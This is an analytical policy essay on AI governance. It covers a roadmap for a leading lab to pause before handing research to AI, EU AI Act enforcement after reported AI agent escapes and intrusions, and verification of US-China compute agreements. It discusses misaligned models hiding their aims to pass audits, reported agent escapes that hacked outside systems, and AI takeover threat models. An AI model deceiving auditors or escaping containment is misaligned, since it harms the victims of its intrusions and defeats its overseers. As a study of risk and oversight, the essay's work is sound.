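In Plan C, a responsible company leads its nearest competitor, American or foreign, by 1 to 12 months. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they lean towards continuing development, and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The roadmap can also apply to a US government that regulates AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China.

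The plan is built around handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work. It has four phases:

1. Preparation has already begun. It lasts until AI more than triples the speed of the labour that goes into AI research, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025.
2. During mitigation, AI systems are capable enough to do serious damage if they secretly work against the company. They are also very useful for safety research.
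3. The pause starts when AI reaches the lowest level of general capability at which handoff could work. The company stops making its models more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy enough for handoff.
4. After handoff, AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. They also make the strategic decisions and deal with threats from outside.

### Why the company waits before pausing

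The company could stop earlier, but a month of lead is worth more once AI can do more of the safety research. The roadmap contains a rough rule for how much more:

safety research speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

The exponent is below 1 because safety research is less well understood than ordinary AI research and harder to check. When AI triples the speed of AI research labour, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast (3^0.6). At a fifteenfold speed-up, which the roadmap associates with superhuman programming, it goes about 5.1 times as fast. A month of lead therefore yields more than two and a half times as much safety research at the second point as at the first. Researchers can also learn more by studying models that are closer to the dangerous ones.

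Waiting beyond the point where handoff could work would add danger and probably little benefit. People have to understand the AI systems' research before they can rely on it, and the roadmap expects this understanding to become the bottleneck. Smarter AI would then produce results faster than anyone could check them. This reasoning only works if the risk before the handoff threshold is fairly low compared with the risk after it, which the roadmap assumes without saying so.

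The threshold is also hard to place. One author gives an 80% interval of 5 to 100 times for how much AI would speed up AI research at the threshold. If the 0.6 rule still held, safety research would go 2.6 to 16 times as fast, so the company would know very little in advance about what its pause could achieve.

The recommended timing changes in some circumstances. A company with a large lead can add an earlier pause. If rivals advance mainly by using stolen models, the leader loses almost none of its lead by going slowly, because the rivals slow down too. In a desperate race where nobody will stop, the safety team may have to wait until AI is more capable to finish the basic preparations for handoff.

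### Why some lead must be left over

The pause shouldn't use up the whole lead, because the race continues after handoff. The AI systems in charge still have to align their successors, and if doing that safely takes longer than doing it carelessly, a careless rival can overtake them. With no lead left, they would have to take the same shortcuts as the rival to keep up.

How much of a lead the company needs depends on how much the safe methods disadvantage whoever uses them. If the disadvantage is small, the leader can give the methods away and rivals have little reason to refuse them. If it is large, the leader's AI systems must either stay ahead of everyone else or find a way to stop them, through regulation, a deal or sabotage. The company therefore has to decide how much of its lead to keep before it knows how large the disadvantage will be.

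The roadmap describes misaligned takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. Plan C is meant to make the best use of limited resources, and the company would sometimes proceed at substantial risk because it expected the alternative to be worse. According to the roadmap, real companies will probably do worse than this. It says a company is likely to push capabilities past the threshold without a proper pause and then lose track of what its AI systems are doing, so that handoff happens without anyone choosing it.

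### The arithmetic of slack

Let p be the share of the safety work that AI can speed up, and k the factor by which it does so. The rest goes at human pace. If the company has L months of slack, the amount of ordinary work it gets done, in months, is:

W = L ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold. Work that used to take a month would then take 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 months, so six months would be enough for about 21 months of ordinary work. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the figure falls to about 11 months.

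| Months spent on safety work | 80% of work ten times as fast | 50% of work ten times as fast | 80% of work done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 21.4 | 10.9 | 30 |
| 12 | 42.9 | 21.8 | 60 |

The share of work done at human pace matters more than the speed of the AI. If AI did its 80% instantly, six months would still yield 30 months of work. Cutting the human share from 20% to 10%, with AI no faster than before, would yield nearly 32 months. The roadmap estimates an average speed-up of about three times between the threefold and fifteenfold points, which would yield 18 months.

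Preparation can reduce the human-pace work left for the pause. Suppose the company has 30 months of ordinary work to do, with 20% of it at human pace. That takes 8.4 months (6 at human pace, plus 2.4 for the rest), which is too long for a six-month pause. If people finish half of the human-pace work before the pause begins, 5.4 months remain. This only works for tasks that researchers can identify and do early, such as building tests, and not for studying a model that doesn't exist yet.

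The formula also counts every month of lead as a working month. A company with a six-month lead that reserves one month for after handoff, and loses another while executives argue about whether to stop, has four working months left. Those four months are worth about 14 months of ordinary work at the more optimistic of the two tenfold rates, and about 7 at the other.

### How long leads are

The best public evidence of the lead's size is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at four months using its Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. Most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight, so the lag also roughly measures how far China is behind the United States.

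How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best one, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind in hacking ability, and lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. The newsletter Interconnects reports a gap of roughly three to seven months on Epoch's index since DeepSeek released its R1 model. It also notes that Epoch and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, both use simple test setups rather than the software that models learn to work with in training. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A four-month gap on public tests would be nearly eight months on private ones, though some of the difference may come from faults at the outside companies that host open models for private testing.

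A lag of four to eight months falls within Plan C's range. But the leading company's nearest rival may well be another American company with closed models, and the lead over that rival could be much shorter. Even Anthropic's lead with Mythos was only several months, by Amodei's account. However, comparisons of published models miss whatever the leader has built but not released, which would make its real lead longer.

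A company can't simply read its lead off these figures, because they look backwards. A six-month lag means that the rival is where the leader was six months ago. If the rival now progresses twice as fast as the leader did then, it needs only three months to catch up. The amount of ordinary safety work that the leader can do in that time is:

W = lag × (speed-up of safety work ÷ speed-up of the rival)

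If AI speeds up the leader's safety research and the rival's progress equally, the effects cancel out, and a six-month lag is worth only six months of ordinary work. The leader gains more than that only if AI helps its safety researchers more than it helps the rival. The roadmap's rule suggests the opposite for labour, but the rival also needs computing power to run experiments, and it has to work with weaker AI until it catches up.

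In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so China would slow down if the United States did. In that case, the lead would last longer than the lag suggests. This doesn't help much against an American rival that develops its own methods.

### How fast takeoff could be

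How much rivals speed up depends on takeoff, the period in which AI accelerates AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out whether progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Their model belongs to the same family as the growth equation that Shah and colleagues used, but it treats the capability of AI models as a separate step between better algorithms and faster research. The feedback loop sustains its own acceleration if:

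r × a × b > 1

Here r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. The second factor, a, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on Epoch's index. The third, b, measures how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues take b to be about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

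They find that the loop would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, about 60% of that threshold. The estimate has been rising.

A loop below the threshold for a runaway explosion can still speed up rivals enough for a company to lose much of its lead. If r, a and b stay constant and training compute is fixed, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1 ÷ (1 − s), compared with the rate without AI's help. At a strength of 0.6, the growth rate is 2.5 times as high.

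The 9% figure is based on weak data. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but research doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to code. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

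The computing power needed for experiments could also hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A thousand AI researchers with ideas to test would still have to share the same chips. Human judgement and good training data could run short too. But two of the paper's authors, in a note published by METR (2026), don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. They call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that full self-improvement isn't inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

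A company might not notice when the loop becomes strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next development cycle. AI research can cross that line before anyone sees progress speed up, and it needn't do so at any particular level of capability. This is a problem for Plan C, which starts its pause at a set level of capability. By the time the leader's models reach that level, rivals may already be catching up faster than the leader planned for.

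Others expect a slower takeoff. The blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI will help to build better models, but argues that many barriers to a sudden takeoff are harder for more capable AI to remove than people tend to assume. A slow takeoff would help the company because rivals would need longer to catch up. But it might also mean that AI was doing less of the safety research, so each month of lead would be worth less.

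### Whether three months could be enough

Kokotajlo thinks that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI, mainly because failures can stay hidden. An AI system that understands its situation and has the wrong aims might behave well until it no longer needs to, so developers can't just run a test, fix whatever goes wrong and repeat. He also expects delays to add up. Developers may change their technical approach several times on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs for each approach, and they may have to stop and redo some of those runs. Safety measures that require money or computing power can also take time, for example by making a training run longer.

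He also argues from experience that most things take more than three months and that nobody has yet made a mind smarter than themselves that shares their values. This is the weakest part of his case, because past projects didn't have millions of AI researchers. He does take AI help into account, though. He thinks people alone would probably need more than a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast would need only a few years.

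If the work needed would take a decade at human pace, doing 80% of it ten times as fast would still require a lead of about 34 months, far more than Plan C allows. To finish in six months, the company would have to work twenty times as fast overall, which is impossible if more than 5% of the work stays at human pace, however fast the AI is.

People who expect alignment to be easier would start with less work. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a method that doesn't need a deep breakthrough. The developer audits a model several times during training. If the audits find signs of misalignment, staff quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind training far enough to try again, and repeat until the model appears well aligned. If one round took two weeks, a three-month pause would allow about six attempts, and Plan C might be enough for a fairly capable model.

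The two sides disagree mostly about how far to trust the audits. If audits catch nearly all misalignment, the work consists of quick repairs, and AI can speed up much of it. If a model can pass every audit while hiding its aims, six clean results could all be wrong. Kokotajlo's argument seems stronger for the models at the end of Plan C than for those at the beginning, because the later models would be better at hiding things and would be taking over the company's decisions. But he hasn't shown that models will hide their aims and pass the audits, and better audits could greatly reduce the time needed.

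### What research can add to a lead

Research can make each month of slack more productive by letting AI systems do more of the work, reducing the amount that people have to check, and allowing some of the slow tasks to be done before the pause. But it can't make a rival wait, so even perfect alignment tools, which would shorten the pause the company needs, might not shorten it enough. If the tools took three months to apply and the rival was two months behind, the company would still have to choose between finishing the work and staying ahead.

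The roadmap proposes using AI labour to gain time. AI could help build equipment to check that other countries keep an agreement, and could demonstrate dangers to make governments more willing to slow down. This could be some of the most valuable work AI does in the plan. All of it still depends on a government seeing the demonstration and deciding to act.

The company's leaders also have a reason not to spend the lead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. If he is right, a company that pauses for six months gives up a chance at a lasting advantage as well as six months of sales. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead shows that a company can at least state an intention to spend it.

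A company that has used up its lead could also stop making its models more capable and let itself be overtaken. It would move all its resources to safety research and offer the results to whoever takes the lead. Redwood Research listed this as a possible end point in an earlier plan for a responsible developer, along with automated safety research and a coordinated pause of more than four months. According to the roadmap, this may look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but it is doubtful that any chief executive would agree to it. Even if one did, the rival might not use the methods.

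An auditor should therefore assess three claims about a company's lead separately. Whether six months is enough time to prepare for handoff is mostly a research question. Whether the company has six months depends on its competitors, and whether it spends them on safety depends on its executives and board.

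## Enforcing the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models

A company unwilling to give up its lead for safety might still slow down if a regulator required it to. The strongest law of this kind now in force is the European Union's AI Act. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

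A plan that relies on regulators to enforce the law assumes that the law covers the dangerous act, the regulator finds out about it, its staff understand what they find, officials decide to act, and the company complies before the harm happens. By early December 2026 the Commission was partway through these steps with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Duties and powers

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to harm public health, security or society on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the Commission is reviewing the threshold.

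*Article 55* of the Act sets out the main duties. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control among these risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

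The Commission has four main powers:

- **Information.** It can demand documents and answers. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* reproduces the list of offences, which includes ignoring a request and giving incomplete or misleading answers.
- **Evaluation.** It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can get access to the weights and to anything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers try.
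- **Measures.** It can ask a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. These are called requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined.
- **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission's *Article 101* and the Prighter text set out.

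The percentage is the higher figure for any company with annual sales above €500 million. But 3% of a year's sales is only about 11 days' worth (0.03 × 365), and a company whose sales have since doubled would take in that much in less than six days. The threat of a fine could still outweigh the cost of a short delay, because a delay rarely costs a developer all its sales. The fine probably wouldn't deter a company that expected a few months' head start to decide the race. Losing the European market would cost a company much more than paying it.

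Even if a model is banned from the European market, its provider could go on using it in California to build the next one. Requests to reduce a risk might cover more of the company's internal work, but the Commission can make them only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Article 93 does not explicitly let the Commission halt a training run, which several safety plans would need.

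### Models that never leave the company

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model available only inside the company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

The texts are mixed on whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Recital 97*, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, would always subject models with systemic risk to the relevant duties, but it excludes models used before their release for the "sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product. It makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that an internal use can count as placing a model on the market if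 it is essential for providing a product or service to others.

On this reading, the Act probably covers an unreleased frontier model that helps run a company's chatbot. Using a model only to run experiments for the next generation looks much more like research, even if the model is more capable than anything on sale. Plans to address the risk of AI speeding up AI research need regulators to oversee this use, but a developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply until it sells the model.

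The Commission has some good arguments that the Act applies before a model is released. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act applied only after release. But both fit most easily with a model that eventually reaches the market, so they don't settle whether the Act covers one that never does. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

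An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. This approach might be enough to punish a company afterwards, but it is a poor way to prevent escapes, because the duty to contain a model would start only after containment had failed.

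Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a more useful theory from people familiar with the case, who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the company already had a duty before anything went wrong. The courts may have to decide which theory is right.

### From the first briefing to a formal probe

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them on the summer's incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That is encouraging, but the Commission found out only because the companies had noticed the intrusions and chose to report them. Regulators couldn't have relied on the victims to report them, because some hadn't noticed anything.

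The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and divides them into two sets. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and went to developers that the Commission didn't name. The other covered copyright and transparency, which have little to do with models escaping, and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

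OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays but could not confirm independently. The French technology site KultureGeek, in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), says the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their replies on 24 November.

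Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or an order against either company.

The replies came more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had repaired its research environments in the meantime. The Commission can still learn a lot from what went wrong in July, but many of the safeguards it had asked about no longer existed in the same form.

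### Staff and test environments

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in the months before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In the spring, Anthropic moved more than three times as many product engineers to security and related work as that unit had staff. A regulator doesn't need as many engineers as the companies it supervises, because it can make them produce the evidence, but its staff still have to check every provider's arguments for weaknesses.

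The Office can draw on outside help. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts who advise on evaluations and can alert the Office to systemic risks. The experts held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance, including a contract to evaluate the safety of AI agents.

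People who know frontier models well often work with the companies that make them. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the panel, and his organisation, Apollo Research, has agreed to place evaluators inside OpenAI. Before appointing any expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it shrinks a small pool of candidates.

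The Commission is building secure environments so that it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Building them will be difficult, as the summer's escapes showed. If the Commission ever held a frontier model's weights, it would also need to protect them from the same state attackers that the developer faces.

The Commission should now find it easier to get access to models, because since August it has been able to fine a company simply for blocking an evaluation. It had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, as The Next Web reports.

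### The decision to act

The AI Office plans to start with informal compliance dialogues and use its formal powers when these aren't enough. Even then, it can open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Negotiation may be the quickest way to get a problem fixed, because a company that agrees to a change has less reason to fight it in court, but it also gives a company that wants to delay many opportunities to do so.

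Any serious penalty would fall on American companies and could bring a response from Washington. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The fine is good evidence that the Commission will act against a large American company, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its other services. But officials considering a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic now have to weigh the safety benefit against possible damage to European exporters outside the AI industry.

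### Twelve months and three doublings

Suppose that the whole procedure takes twelve months, from the first request for information to a company's compliance. One common way to track AI progress is the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. If that length doubles every d months, then over a procedure of m months it grows by a factor of:

2^(m ÷ d)

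With a doubling time of four months, the tasks the best models can do become eight times as long in twelve months. A regulator that took that long over a case about a model capable of two-hour tasks would close it when the best models could do 16-hour ones. Even in six months, roughly the time from the break-in to a probe opened in mid-January, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long.

The four-month doubling time is uncertain. METR, which developed the measure, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that range in the spring of 2026, so nobody can be sure how fast task length has grown since. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even if task length doubled about every seven months, as METR estimated earlier, tasks would become 3.3 times as long during a one-year case.

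How much this matters depends on what the Commission orders. An order to fix one model's safeguards could be useless by the time it arrives, because the company may have replaced the model. An order to assess risks properly before every training run would apply to later models too. Companies may also comply without any order, to avoid a case against them.

The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its procedural rules took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and they allow urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before a formal case has begun. In an ordinary case, a provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the Commission has up to five years after the conduct to impose a fine.

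Interim measures are the quickest remedy, but they still require a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, a dangerous model used only for research wouldn't meet this condition, however urgent the danger.

### Tests, budgets and mandates

Research affects how much the Act requires of providers. Article 55 requires them to evaluate models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. If the best available tests can't show whether a model is hiding its aims, a company can comply fully without finding out. Better evaluations would strengthen this duty without a change in the law. They could also shorten an enforcement case, for example by letting the AI Office rerun a developer's safety tests in days.

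| Condition | What research can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the dangerous act | Evidence of which internal uses are dangerous | A clear mandate from legislators or judges |
| The regulator finds out | Software that detects and records incidents | A duty to report, with penalties for silence |
| Staff understand the evidence | Evaluation and audit methods | Salaries, computing power and secure facilities |
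| Officials decide to act | Test results that are hard to dispute | Political backing in a trade dispute |
| The company complies in time | Quick tests and ready-made safeguards | Willingness to use urgent powers, and obedience |

The items in the right-hand column require money and political effort, and some would take years to change. The EU could hire more evaluators in its next budgets, but extending the Act to all internal use might need new legislation.

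### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal regulator, so binding rules come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is clearer than the EU's law about internal use, because developers must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's limit of 3% of sales would allow a fine of up to $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

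New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar aims. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should reduce regulators' dependence on what companies say about themselves. But if the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it would grow more than 13-fold in the fifteen months between October 2026 and the start of 2028.

The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that broke the accord might be embarrassed, but nobody could take it to court.

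The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order can't repeal those laws, so overriding them would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The binding national rules that OpenAI wants from Congress could be an improvement if they came with a well-funded regulator and covered internal use. If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, developers would be left with the voluntary accord.

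## Verifying a US-China agreement: AI 2040's Plan A

National regulators cannot stop training runs in other countries. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would need its own way to check that the other was complying. The most detailed public design for this is Plan A, the July 2026 scenario in which both governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so whether anyone would sign such a deal is a separate question from whether the inspections would work.

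### The parts of the deal

Plan A regulates chips because only a few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacture them, including TSMC, Intel and SMIC. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote parts of the scenario, but the views in the post are his own. The rules mainly cover specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. Ordinary phones and laptops don't contain such chips, according to the blog's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

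The governments would also track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres called whitesites. Each country could send auditors to the other's whitesites and install monitoring equipment there.

From the early 2030s, companies in both countries could train more capable models, but only up to a ceiling that the governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it to work on alignment until around 2040. During this time, safety would depend mainly on keeping the AI contained. Very little data could leave the data centres, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor the models.

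Companies would have to publish their AI research, which would make it harder to hide a dangerous breakthrough or train a secret loyalty into a model. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that the world could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them.

Finally, each country would put some of its newest data centres where its rival could easily destroy them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, mentions Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal could lose the computing power it needed to profit from cheating. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. Friedman objects that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather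 than countries with interests of their own.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Alexander reports that Plan A estimates the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to many of the others. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

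The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating, assuming China started a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. A hidden share of 1.5% is therefore slightly above the pessimistic end of that range.

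Smuggling gives some idea of how reliable sales records are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, the price of only a few hundred H100s.

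Some smuggled chips may be in large data centres that inspectors could easily find. The export controls also lacked the Chinese government's help, which Plan A would at least formally require. But a government that meant to cheat could use the same smuggling routes, and the sales records would end with a front company. The smuggling figures therefore cast doubt on using records to trace scattered chips, but they are weaker evidence about how well inspectors could find large data centres.

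### Why a hidden project might fall behind

Suppose there are 20 million AI chips when the deal begins. If 1.5% stay hidden, a secret project has 300,000 chips and the monitored data centres have 19.7 million, about 66 times as many.

The secret project could still do a great deal. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, the number of operations per day is:

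300,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 10^25

At that rate, the project would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about a day. Plan A therefore can't stop a determined cheater from training powerful models, and it relies on the monitored projects staying far ahead.

AI 2040 gives two main reasons to expect this. The first is that a secret project would struggle to get new chips, because auditors would track them from the factory. If the monitored stock doubled every year, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.05% in five years. The second is that the two governments would try to make most progress come from larger training runs, which need chips, rather than from better algorithms, which a secret project could copy once they were published. Alexander reports AI 2040's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a runaway loop of self-improvement that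 gave its country a decisive advantage.

A single figure understates the uncertainty in AI 2040's estimate. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They also think secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated most programming. In their scenario it begins a year earlier, when the world has many more chips than in the example above. At one point their median estimate for a secret project was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that the United States would find some of them.

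A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post raised a more basic problem. Researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that even modest hardware could run a superintelligence, and Plan A would require them to publish it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If algorithms make each chip g times as useful every year, the 300,000 hidden chips match what all 20 million could do at the start after this many years:

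t = ln(20,000,000 ÷ 300,000) ÷ ln(g)

With threefold progress, that takes just under four years. If the deal slowed progress to 1.5-fold, it would take a little over ten years. The monitored projects would benefit from the same algorithms, so the secret project wouldn't catch up with them. But it might still reach a dangerous level, and a large lead would do little good if the hidden AI could do irreversible harm.

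The commenter wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who passed it on. One of the plan's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about a very efficient algorithm and either could secretly use it. The commenter accepted that this would be very bad, but still preferred it to giving the algorithm to everyone.

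A variant called Plan A* would instead limit the supply of chips, which would slow improvements in algorithms. Its proponent thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. But if governments stopped adding monitored chips, the hidden ones would remain a larger share of the total.

### A stricter agreement from MIRI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose halting progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

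Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, a small group with 16 chips could break the rule on approval in about 18 days, by reaching 10^22 operations, but would need about five years to reach 10^24 and break the outright ban.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the computing power needed for a given result kept falling to a third of its level each year, then after five years a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

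Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, which would make a ban easier to check than it sounds. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

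| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Develop AI in step and reach superintelligence around 2040 | Halt progress until superintelligence is safe to build |
| New training | Allowed up to a shared, rising ceiling | No runs above 10^24 operations |
| Existing chips | Trace nearly all and move them to whitesites | Trace them and monitor any large group |
| Research | Public, with limits on dangerous methods | No research that advances AI towards superintelligence |
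| Response to cheating | Destroy the cheater's computing power | Sanctions first, then disruption of the project |

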